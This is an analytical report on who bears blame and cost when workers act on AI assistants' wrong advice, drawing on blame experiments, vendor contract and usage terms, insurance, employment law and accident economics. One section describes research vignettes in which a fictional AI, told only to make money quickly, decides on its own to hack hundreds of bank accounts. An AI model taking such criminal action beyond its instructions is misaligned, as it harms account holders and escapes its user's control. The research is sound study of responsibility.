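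Avery also tested a remedy by having half of a new group of 80 read an extra passage about research showing that people perform badly when they take over from machines. Those who read it averaged 49.4, and the others averaged 38.3. The passage said that such handoffs set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer it suggested. Still, the result suggests that a worker can benefit from explaining why the error was hard to catch.

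A nine-point gap on a questionnaire does not necessarily lead to a harsher penalty. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let people impose real, if small, punishments. First, 60 participants chose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while £1.60 went to a charity. Some had read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by the AI model GPT-4, and others had read none. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish the chooser for each combination of choice and advice. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money, and each point took three from the chooser. They also divided responsibility between the chooser and the adviser.

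| What the selfish chooser had read | Average points spent on punishment | Responsibility (0 = all the chooser's, 100 = all the adviser's) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 | – |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 | 16.6 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 | 15.9 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and it made no difference whether an AI or a person had written it. The experiment was large enough that a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely. Yet when asked about responsibility, participants put more of it on choosers who had followed an AI than on those who had followed a person. The gap was only two points in 100, and Leib and colleagues treat the responsibility results as exploratory.

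They suggest several reasons why the answers about responsibility differ from the punishments. Punishing cost money, unlike stating an opinion. People had to weigh the adviser against the chooser when they answered the question about responsibility, but they could punish only the chooser. Their simplest explanation is that a two-point difference is too small to show up in the penalties.

The effect of the advice was also modest. Compared with selfish choosers who had received no advice, those who had followed selfish advice lost about 13p less, and those who had ignored generous advice lost about 8p more. People may therefore punish a worker slightly less if she followed an assistant's bad advice, and more if a chat record shows that she ignored its good advice. Participants seem to give some credit for following advice of any kind, since they punished even generous choosers slightly more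 if the choosers had ignored selfish advice.

Every chooser in this experiment knew which option was selfish, so none of them made an honest mistake. They were more like a clerk who backdates a tax form than one who trusts a wrong deadline. The participants who punished them saw which option the advice favoured but not its text, so very persuasive advice could not have earned a chooser extra sympathy.

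AI advisers received fairly similar shares of the responsibility in the two projects, 37.6 in Avery's bail case and 35.7 in the later experiment. The shares for human advisers differed more, at 46.8 and 37.8. This may be because Avery's human adviser was an acknowledged expert, while the human advice in the later experiment came from ordinary participants. The difference may also be due to chance. Avery's groups had only 65 people each, so the true gap between the human and the AI adviser could plausibly have been anywhere from about one point to 17. The larger experiment suggests that this gap is usually small.

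### Who chose the harmful act

People do not always blame the human most. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants in Britain and the United States about a fictional AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

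When Brown told the AI to break into the accounts, participants gave him 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When he only told it to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to hack the bank, they gave him 50 and the AI 74. They apparently based blame on who had decided to commit the crime.

The researchers then reversed the roles, making the story closer to that of a worker following advice. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it himself, he received a blame score of 87 and the AI 57. When the AI told him only to make money quickly and he thought of the hacking, he received 94 and the AI 26. An AI that recommends a specific violation receives a good deal of blame, but less than the person who carries it out.

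Brown received a blame rating of about 87 both when he gave the order to hack the bank and when he followed it. In these versions, people blamed the human more than the machine in both roles. Carro and Lagnado think this may be because people see a machine as having less freedom to refuse an order.

People don't need expertise to see that hacking a bank is wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would judge a buyer who believes her company's assistant when it misstates the gift limit. She did not choose to break a rule. If observers look for whoever chose the violation, they should blame her less than they blamed Brown, but nobody in these experiments judged a case like hers.

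### Adding a developer

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had not tested the AI's security properly. In the version where the AI had decided to hack the bank, Brown's blame was 36, down from 50 in the story without a developer. The AI's blame fell only from 74 to 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The developer received 82, the most of the three.

In the new story, Brown had also left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. That ought to have made him look worse, which makes the fall in his blame more striking. But when he had ordered the hacking himself, his blame stayed at about 87, even though the developer in that version had known of the danger and released the AI anyway.

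The fall from 50 to 36 is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The two figures also come from groups that the researchers recruited for separate experiments, and the stories differed in other details. For example, in the earlier story Brown wanted the money for a political campaign.

The developer in this story had done something specific and careless. In Avery's crash experiments, the reports described no failure by the company that created the AI, and participants assigned nearly all the fault to the driver, even though they could also blame the company. Pointing out that a vendor or employer was involved may help a worker very little. She would probably do better to show a specific failure, such as that her employer had never tested the assistant on deadlines.

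### Removing the AI

A court cannot make an AI system pay, so jurors who would like to blame one have to blame someone else. Nguyen and colleagues studied whom people blame instead. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, taught them a simplified legal test of fault, and gave each of them two of four stories about AI and a $100,000 loss. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and its deployer. The deployer had also built the AI, so it was closer to a vendor than to an employer. Participants then learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and divided the 100% again among the other three.

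At first, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. They did so most often when its maker had contributed to the harm. They blamed the AI in about 40% of answers when it had leaked a manuscript, but in fewer than 10% when it had written a safe diet plan with a suitable warning.

The leaked manuscript is a good example of what happened next. An author's publisher advised him to consider sharing his unpublished novel through view-only links, but he forgot and emailed the file to a few friends. One of them, an editor, uploaded it to the AI and asked it to write feedback. The AI's maker used uploads for training by default, and other people later got long excerpts out of the AI and posted them online. The author lost a $100,000 book deal. One juror's answers changed like this:

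| | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |
| If the deployer had taken the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three shares had grown in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |

The last two rows are the benchmarks that Nguyen and colleagues used to measure what they call "blame leakage". Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take over the AI's 15%. Compared with that, the author gained 15 points and the editor 10, so 25 points leaked. This is more than the AI's original 15 points because the juror also took 10 points off the deployer.

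Under the proportional measure, the AI's share should be spread over the other three in the ratio the juror first gave them. Each share is divided by 0.85, the part of the fault that was not the AI's, so the editor's 35% becomes 41.2%. Compared with these adjusted shares, the author gained about 13 points and the editor about 4, a leak of 17. By either measure, this juror moved blame onto people, and more onto the author than the editor.

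Among the answers that had blamed the AI, blame leaked in 71 of 97 (73%) by the absolute measure but in only 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional measure, which does not work for the two answers that had put all the fault on the AI. Blame leaked to the user, the nearest equivalent here to a worker, in about half of the answers by the absolute measure and about one in six by the proportional one.

The right measure depends on who should answer for an AI's mistakes. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee will prefer the absolute measure and conclude that most of these jurors blamed the deployer too little. The proportional measure will suit someone who thinks the AI's share should be treated like a bankrupt defendant's, which nobody can collect and which American courts usually spread proportionally.

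Both measures have a weakness. The absolute measure counts a leak even when a juror sincerely thinks the deployer did nothing wrong, and the researchers wrote the deployer as blameless in two of the four stories. The proportional measure can miss a cost to the user. Another juror began with the same percentages and ended with 12% for the author, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the editor. That counts as no leak, but if each party pays only its own share, the editor owes $41,000 instead of $35,000 for the same conduct.

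The 27% figure is safer to cite for the claim that jurors turn against users and victims. The 73% figure shows that many jurors do not see an AI's fault as its maker's fault, though some do. One participant wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without learning that the AI could not bear fault, so some of the people who changed their answers might have done so anyway. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors argue with each other.

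In the last round, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. They rarely changed an answer enough to alter who could collect what. Among those who had learned a rule with a cut-off, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned only rules without one. One participant made what they called "a small adjustment", cutting a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the victim's compensation.

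Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, which would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay.

### Apparent control and actual control

In both studies, people blamed whoever seemed to be in charge of the harmful act. Avery's participants put nearly all the fault on the driver, who was holding the wheel at the time of the crash. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the user, who had asked it for money but had not chosen the hacking.

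Observers were much worse at allowing for limits on that control. Drivers who had only moments to react still got most of the blame, and the judge got more than half, although judges in that court almost never overrode the AI. Avery's participants split the blame evenly only after reading why taking over from a machine is hard. So observers assign blame according to the control they can see. To an outsider who doesn't know about the quota, an insurance handler who approves 90 recommendations a day looks much like one who approves five.

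It is less clear why people treat humans and machines differently. Avery argues that people assign more fault to those they think capable of moral judgement. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and higher ratings went with more fault. However, humans and machines differ in many other ways that could produce the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between participants blaming the AI and seeing something like a mind in the AI tools they use. For example, participants blamed an AI for deleting files without asking, which doesn't require believing that it has feelings.

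Carro and Lagnado review earlier studies with mixed results. In some, people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, while in another they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same farming decision. Fumble bias is probably real in some situations, but these findings don't justify treating it as a general law about humans and machines.

### Managers who decide on discipline

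None of the four projects studied managers deciding whether to discipline a worker. Wiles and colleagues asked managers about accountability, but for documents the managers had reviewed themselves.

A manager's position differs from a juror's in ways that could lead her to blame the worker more or less. She knows the worker and may know how hard the error was to spot. But she may also have set the workload or chosen the AI assistant, and blaming the worker would draw attention away from that. She also doesn't assign percentages of fault as a juror might, so even if she thinks the worker was 30% at fault, she still has to decide whether to give a warning.

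A proper test would recruit managers who handle discipline and give each of them a personnel file about a payroll clerk who filed a tax form late because she followed a wrong deadline. The researchers would randomly vary whether she got the date from the company's own AI assistant, a public chatbot, a colleague, or her own misreading of the tax authority's website, and whether she had time to check it. Each manager would then choose between no action, coaching, a written warning and dismissal.

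The most useful thing to vary would be the manager's own role. Some managers would read that they had introduced the assistant and set the clerk's quota, and others that they came from another department. If the first group punished the clerk more for the same mistake, that would be good evidence that managers protect themselves by shifting blame to the worker.

Researchers would need roughly 360 managers in each group, more than ten times as many as in Avery's first crash experiment, to reliably detect a fall in written warnings from 40% to 30%. Even then, the managers would be judging an invented clerk they would never have to face or replace, so researchers would have to check the results against real disciplinary records, which employers rarely publish.

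## What vendor contracts and acceptable-use terms do with the loss

The employer and the vendor have usually agreed in advance how much of the loss the vendor will pay, whatever jurors or managers think of the worker's mistake. The agreement is normally the vendor's standard business contract, which a small customer accepts with a click.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when a customer accepts them or first uses the service, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's Services Agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a notice on the company's forum. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' terms, dates the agreement's current edition to 1 January 2026. Microsoft applies the version of its Product Terms current when a customer buys or renews a subscription, and keeps that version fixed for that subscription.

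### Wrong answers and the duty to check them

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that its assistant's answers are right. Anthropic supplies them "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, but not that the answers will be accurate. So if the assistant gives a payroll clerk the wrong tax deadline, her employer cannot claim breach of contract for that error alone.

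Both companies also make the customer responsible for checking the AI's output. OpenAI's customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging their accuracy. Anthropic's customer must decide where human review is appropriate and must warn its users that factual statements "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". Staff who use an in-house assistant presumably count as users, so an employer that never passes on the warning would breach its contract with Anthropic. A worker facing discipline for trusting the assistant can point that out.

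OpenAI takes the same approach in its products for particular professions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information and not to rely mainly on it in decisions about a patient. ChatGPT for Financial Services is for "informational purposes only", and users remain responsible for their decisions. Leaving the checking to doctors is harder to defend if the hospital bought the product so that each doctor could see more patients.

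### Who covers whose claims

Anthropic and OpenAI each indemnify business customers, but only against intellectual property claims. If a company publishes a brochure that an assistant wrote, the vendor may cover a claim that the text infringes someone's copyright, but not a claim that it misstates the law. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment has the same limit. Google Cloud lists the AI services that its additional indemnity covers, so a customer also has to check that its assistant is on the list.

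The customer indemnifies the vendor in return, and this indemnity can cover claims over bad advice. Anthropic's customers must cover outsiders' claims that relate to the data they entered or to use that broke Anthropic's usage rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement goes further and includes claims related to "Customer Content", which means the AI's answers as well as the customer's questions.

In the accounting firm example, the client lost $100,000, and the vendor, OpenAI, was 40% at fault, with the firm and its clerk responsible for the rest. If the client collects $40,000 from OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the firm to reimburse it under the indemnity clause, because the client's claim related to an answer from OpenAI's model. The firm would then bear the whole $100,000, including its clerk's share. The firm could reply that the clause was never meant to cover OpenAI's own carelessness, and American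 courts often require clear wording before they read an indemnity that broadly.

Microsoft's terms require customers to cover any claim arising from "High-Risk Use", meaning use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. This includes claims that "Microsoft was negligent in designing or providing" the service, and no liability cap applies. If Microsoft had to compensate the contractor who lost a finger after a technician followed an assistant's incorrect steps, it could try to recover the money from the technician's employer.

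### The liability cap

Anthropic limits what either side can owe the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It also excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, contracts and goodwill. Both limits apply to negligence and strict product liability, and the only exception is for indemnities.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement has the same 12-month cap, but lifts it for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct as well as for indemnities. The current edition still excludes indirect losses, according to extracts in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. The machine-written summary there also describes a 12-month cap. ConductAtlas reports a cap of 12 months' fees for Google Cloud too. Microsoft's customers have to check their separate licensing agreements for any cap.

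*The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, an article by the American law firm Honigman, describes most vendors' liability caps as covering indemnities too. The caps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms do not. This helps a customer facing a copyright claim but may hurt one whose staff misused the assistant. The caps apply equally to both sides, but the vendor's uncapped indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, while the customer's covers a much wider range.

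A cap on the vendor's liability serves a sensible purpose by keeping prices down. If an assistant gives the same wrong deadline to 4,000 companies and each pays a £5,000 penalty, that one error causes £20 million in losses. A vendor that had to pay for every such error would have to charge much more, including to customers who use the assistant only to tidy up emails. This argument is weaker when the vendor knew about the error and didn't correct it.

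### A violation that costs $2 million

Suppose the purchasing manager's employer pays $100,000 a year for the assistant that wrongly told her she could end a supply contract early, and the breach costs it $2 million. The table shows the most the employer could recover from the vendor under different assumptions.

| Situation | Most the vendor owes | Left with the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The employer has paid a full year's fees and proves a valid claim for a direct loss | $100,000 | $1,900,000 |
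| The same, but it has paid only three months' fees | $25,000 | $1,975,000 |
| The whole loss counts as indirect, such as lost profits | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| The employer proves gross negligence under OpenAI's 2025 terms | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The most likely result is worse for the employer than the one in the first row. Because the vendor never promised a correct answer, the employer needs another basis for its claim, such as negligence. The vendor would then point to the customer's duty to check and argue that the money paid to the supplier was an indirect loss. The result in the last row requires proof of something much worse than one wrong answer. Evidence that the vendor had known about the error for months and ignored repeated complaints might be enough.

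### How common these terms are

Standard terms from a few large vendors may not be typical. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Stanford CodeX centre, 2025) compared AI vendors' contracts with ordinary online software contracts, using data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
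| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

TermScout gave Mack limited, anonymised access to data from thousands of IT contracts, but the AI contracts were only "a sampling". Mack doesn't say how many there were or how they were chosen, so the seven-point difference in vendors' caps could easily be due to chance. The gaps in the last two rows are larger and more likely to be real. The study's main lesson about caps may be that AI vendors copied them from the rest of the software industry.

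Anthropic's promise to comply with the law covers only the laws that apply to providing its service. It does not guarantee that a customer who follows Claude's answers will stay within the law, and the customer separately promises to use the service lawfully.

Some large customers negotiate better terms, but those contracts are usually confidential. Honigman advises customers to ask for specific accuracy thresholds, to ensure that third-party claims over AI answers are not excluded as indirect losses, and to require the vendor to carry insurance for AI errors. This advice is a good guide to what standard contracts leave out, but it does not show how often vendors agree to such terms. The exceptions that vendors mention publicly change what a customer may do with the assistant, not what the vendor pays when it is wrong. Anthropic may adjust its usage rules for certain government customers,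 and OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners.

### Acceptable-use terms

Acceptable-use terms are the vendor's rules on what customers may do with an assistant and what checks they must make. The main contract usually incorporates these rules, so a customer who breaks them also breaches the contract.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, sets requirements for "High-risk AI Recommendations". These include advice to an individual about their own taxes or legal rights, and decisions on insurance claims, hiring, discipline or dismissal. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone relies on it or carries it out. The affected person must also be told that AI was involved.

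The rules have changed quickly. In its *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only to output for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current test depends on the kind of recommendation and excludes internal drafting and research, as well as business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual.

Most everyday office questions therefore fall outside the requirements. A payroll clerk who asks about her company's own filing deadline needs no qualified reviewer under Anthropic's policy. The policy does class the use as high-risk when an accountant uses Claude to advise a client on a personal tax return, or when an HR officer asks it whether to dismiss a particular employee. That employee would also have to be told that AI was used.

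The insurance handler with 90 claims a day is a harder case. Anthropic's policy requires human review before an insurer rejects a claim, but not before it pays one in full. The handler can change the AI's recommendation, but she hardly has time to review it meaningfully, so her employer is probably breaking the policy. Yet under the same policy, the qualified reviewer "remains responsible" for the accuracy of the decision. That wording does not make her legally liable to anyone, but the insurer can quote it when blaming her.

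OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as employment, insurance, credit and law. Google has a similar rule for automated decisions that harm people's rights, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Neither rule clearly covers a worker who asks a question, reads the answer and acts on it, because a human has taken part in the decision. That worker may still have lacked the time or knowledge to review the answer properly.

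OpenAI also restricts professional advice. Its October 2025 wording barred tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presents this as a way to shift liability to users. Muldowney and Bender, in *ChatGPT gave you bad medical advice?*, agreed that nobody should use a chatbot for such advice, but summed up OpenAI's message to the patient as "That's on you". The current wording is aimed at people "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice. An accounting firm that puts an unsupervised tax chatbot on its website would break the rule, but a clerk who asks ChatGPT a legal question for her own work probably would not.

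### When a worker breaks the vendor's rules

An employer answers to the vendor for what its staff do. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold the customer responsible for all activity under its account, even if the worker never saw the contract.

The first thing the employer can lose is its indemnity. Anthropic covers intellectual property claims only if the customer used the service in accordance with the terms. OpenAI withdraws its cover for answers if the customer's staff "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. A marketing employee who ignores a citation warning could therefore lose the company its protection against a copyright claim. Since August 2026, Microsoft's customers have had to follow its published safeguards to keep their copyright protection, according to SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy. The requirement applies to products with configurable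 instructions or safety systems, even if the customer keeps the default settings.

The vendor's indemnity never covered wrong answers, so losing it matters little in most cases of bad advice. The greater danger is the indemnity that the employer owes the vendor. If a tax adviser breaks Anthropic's rules by sending Claude's advice to a client unreviewed, and the client sues Anthropic, the adviser's firm may have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, with no cap. The firm has a partial defence if the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or violation of the law.

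A worker may even breach the vendor's terms by trusting the assistant. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers to use the service or its content "in a way that violates applicable laws". Read literally, this covers a clerk who files an unlawful form because ChatGPT told her it was lawful. It would be perverse to let a vendor rely on a breach that its own product caused, and an arbitrator might well refuse. But the employer would have to make that argument, and the clause does not mention intent.

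The vendor can also cut off access. Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's service if it reasonably believes a single user is breaking the rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI may first ask the customer to suspend the individual account, but it may also suspend the whole service. Microsoft promises to suspend no more than reasonably necessary, and to give notice unless it thinks the matter is too urgent. A company that uses an assistant to answer most customer questions could lose more money from a week's suspension than from the original violation.

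### Insurance

The employer in the $2 million example must still pay at least $1.9 million itself unless it is insured, and insurers are becoming more cautious about AI. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to commercial general liability policies from 2026. According to Honigman, several major insurers have adopted these or similar exclusions. Exclusions are also appearing in policies that cover directors and officers.

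The general liability exclusions matter much more to a company whose contractor loses a finger than to one whose office worker follows bad advice and misses a tax deadline. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A missed tax deadline causes none of these, so a general liability policy would probably not have paid for it even without the exclusions.

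The relevant policy for bad advice to clients is usually professional liability insurance, which an accounting firm buys in case it gives careless advice. A firm with $5 million of this cover might recover the $100,000 its client lost, minus the deductible. Honigman warns, however, that some of these policies may exclude claims arising from reliance on another company's AI tool. Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches, and technology liability insurance is for companies that supply technology, not those that use it. An employer should ask its insurer about AI advice before relying on any of these policies.

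Honigman also cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025 and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses. This suggests that insurers pay for some AI errors but that employers cannot count on it. Specialist AI insurance now exists, though few companies have bought it. Some losses also fall outside what firms may insure, such as fines from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which forbids firms to insure themselves against them.

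### Limits on what a contract can do

A contract between an employer and a vendor does not bind the people their mistakes harm. A client who lost $2 million can sue the employer for the full amount. The client can also sue the vendor, and the contract's liability cap would not limit that claim, though it may be difficult to prove that the vendor owed the client a duty. The contract does not bind regulators either, so a vendor's promise to cover the cost would not have reduced Meta's €91 million fine.

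The parties also cannot waive some liabilities. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents people from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this also applies to a clause that merely limits damages for wilful injury. A vendor that deliberately deceived a customer could therefore not rely on a clause capping damages at a year's fees. But the rule does not help an employer whose assistant simply got a deadline wrong.

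English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and it requires many other limits on liability to be reasonable. British companies that use Claude may not benefit from that requirement, because Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with them.

Courts may rarely get to decide how these clauses apply to bad advice. Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration, which is usually private, so an employer that wins a dispute over the cap may set no precedent that other employers can use.

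### The worker's own position

A worker who uses her employer's assistant is normally not a party to the vendor contract. The cap does not limit what she could claim from the vendor, and the customer's indemnity does not require her to pay the vendor anything. Her obligations come from her employment contract and workplace rules. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* tells people who use ChatGPT at work that "your company's rules come first".

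If she uses a personal account, she has her own contract with the vendor, on harsher terms than a company's. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, cap what Anthropic owes at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A clerk who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. She also agrees to cover Anthropic's losses from her use of the service, with no stated limit. For the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft limits damages to what the user paid in the previous year, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, so someone with a free account could recover nothing. Local law may override some of these terms, and a vendor has little to gain from suing a payroll clerk. Still, a worker who uses a personal account for work takes on a legal risk that she probably hasn't considered.

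The employer may also try to recover the loss from the worker. British insurers agreed to avoid most claims like the one in *Lister v Romford*, but an employer could try to take the money from her pay. In Great Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 allows this only if a statute or her contract authorises the deduction, or if she agreed to it in writing beforehand. Consent given after the mistake does not count, so an employer that discovers a late tax form cannot dock the clerk's wages for it under a repayment agreement she signs afterwards. If her contract already allows deductions for careless losses, she can still dispute whether following the company's own assistant was careless.

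California protects workers more strongly. Employees there cannot sign away their right under the Labor Code to have the employer cover losses from their work. State wage orders also forbid deductions for breakages and cash shortages unless the worker acted dishonestly, wilfully or with gross negligence. Those orders do not mention bad advice, but they treat ordinary carelessness as a cost of doing business. That reasoning applies equally to a clerk who trusted a wrong date.

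Even where the law permits deductions from wages, they can recover only a small part of a large loss. A clerk who earns $50,000 a year and gives up a tenth of her pay would need 380 years to repay $1.9 million.

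## Does the allocation of blame make assistants safer?

A clerk who would need centuries to repay a $1.9 million loss cannot realistically compensate anyone for it. The only good reason to hold her liable would be that the threat makes her more careful. Employers and vendors can pay more, but shifting a loss between them has no overall benefit unless it leads one of them to prevent future violations.

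### The cheapest way to prevent a violation

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, and let that party decide whether prevention is worth the money.

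*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes a test for courts. Learned Hand's formula requires a judge to weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm, whereas this test only requires the judge to decide which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. When an assistant gives a worker the wrong tax deadline, that party is usually the vendor, but when it gives the wrong gift limit, that party may be the employer, which wrote the policy.

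The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that accidents depend on how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. Drivers who must pay for every accident have a reason to drive less as well as more carefully. A vendor that is liable only for carelessness has little reason to stop its assistant answering questions about immigration law, even if careful design still leaves many errors there, while a strictly liable vendor would have to consider stopping because it would pay for those errors.

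Often several parties could each help prevent a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work to argue that a party that stands to lose nothing will invest too little in prevention. The paper argues that current law creates this problem with AI, because the person who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

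### An invented example

In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a year, and 1,000 of them recommend a violation. Workers catch half of those, and each of the other 500 costs $10,000, for a yearly loss of $5 million. The vendor could spend $1 million to halve the number of bad answers. Employers could spend $2 million on extra checking to raise the catch rate from 50% to 80%.

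| Precaution | Violations | Loss | Cost of precaution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $5.0 million | $0 | $5.0 million |
| Vendor's fix | 250 | $2.5 million | $1.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Extra checking | 200 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Both | 100 | $1.0 million | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |

The total cost is lowest with the vendor's fix alone, because adding extra checking to it would cost $2 million and save only another $1.5 million.

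If the employers bear the whole loss, they will pay for the checking, since it saves them $3 million. The vendor will not make its fix, because it gains nothing from it. The total cost is $4 million, half a million more than necessary.

Suppose the vendor bears a fixed share of every loss. Its $1 million fix prevents $2.5 million of losses, so the fix pays off for the vendor only if its share is above 40%. The employers' $2 million of checking prevents $3 million of losses, so it pays off for them only if they bear more than two-thirds of each loss.

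| Vendor's share of each loss | Vendor makes the fix | Employers pay for extra checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | No | Yes | $4.0 million |
| Between 33% and 40% | No | No | $5.0 million |
| Above 40% | Yes | No | $3.5 million |

If the vendor bears 35% of the loss, it would have to spend $1 million to save $875,000, and the employers would have to spend $2 million to save $1.95 million. Neither would act, so this compromise is worse than leaving the whole loss with the employers. With different figures, there might be no split at which neither side acts, but the example shows that splitting a loss does not always give both sides enough reason to act.

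If the vendor bears the whole loss, employers have nothing to lose and may stop asking workers to check the assistant's answers. The figures above assume that workers keep catching half of the bad answers. If they stopped checking, all 500 remaining bad answers would cause violations, and the total would be $6 million even with the fix. The law can reduce this risk by cutting the compensation of employers who neglected ordinary checks.

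Some evidence from aviation suggests that users become less careful when someone else is liable. A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that aircraft became less likely to have an accident once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. The study is much weaker evidence about makers' care than about users', because a manufacturer can do little about an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, whereas a vendor can update an assistant at any time.

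Courts do not set fixed shares of blame in advance. A vendor that skipped a $1 million fix that would have saved $2.5 million looks careless, and a jury might assign it most of the fault. This could persuade the vendor to make the fix even if its average share would be below 40%. But the employer would have to prove that the fix was available and affordable, and the vendor holds most of that evidence. A liability cap can also leave the vendor paying only a tiny share, whatever the jury decides.

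The employers could instead pay the vendor to make the fix. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain easily will settle on the best precaution whoever the law holds liable. Suppose 4,000 equal-sized employers use the assistant. With extra checking, each loses $1,000 a year in total. With the fix, each would lose $625 to violations. Even after paying $250 towards the vendor's costs, it would be $125 better off. But an employer that pays nothing gets the same improved assistant, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

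### Whether prices and reputation can do the same work

The vendor could avoid this problem by making the fix first and then charging everyone more for a better product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still invests in safety because a safer model earns higher fees. It invests more when it charges by subscription than by use.

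However, the provider may invest too little, because it has to bargain over fees and gets only part of its customers' savings. In the invented example, the vendor would have to collect more than 40% of the $2.5 million saving through higher fees, the same threshold as under liability.

Tsoy's model is also a reason to doubt that liability would help. The outcome is similar when the provider is liable for accidents, and the main effect may be higher fees. Minimum safety standards do increase investment in the model, although very strict ones might drive the provider out of the market. These results are theoretical and assume that the firms know how safe the model is and can negotiate. The café owner can't negotiate and may know little about the assistant's accuracy.

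Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It shows how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave October guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

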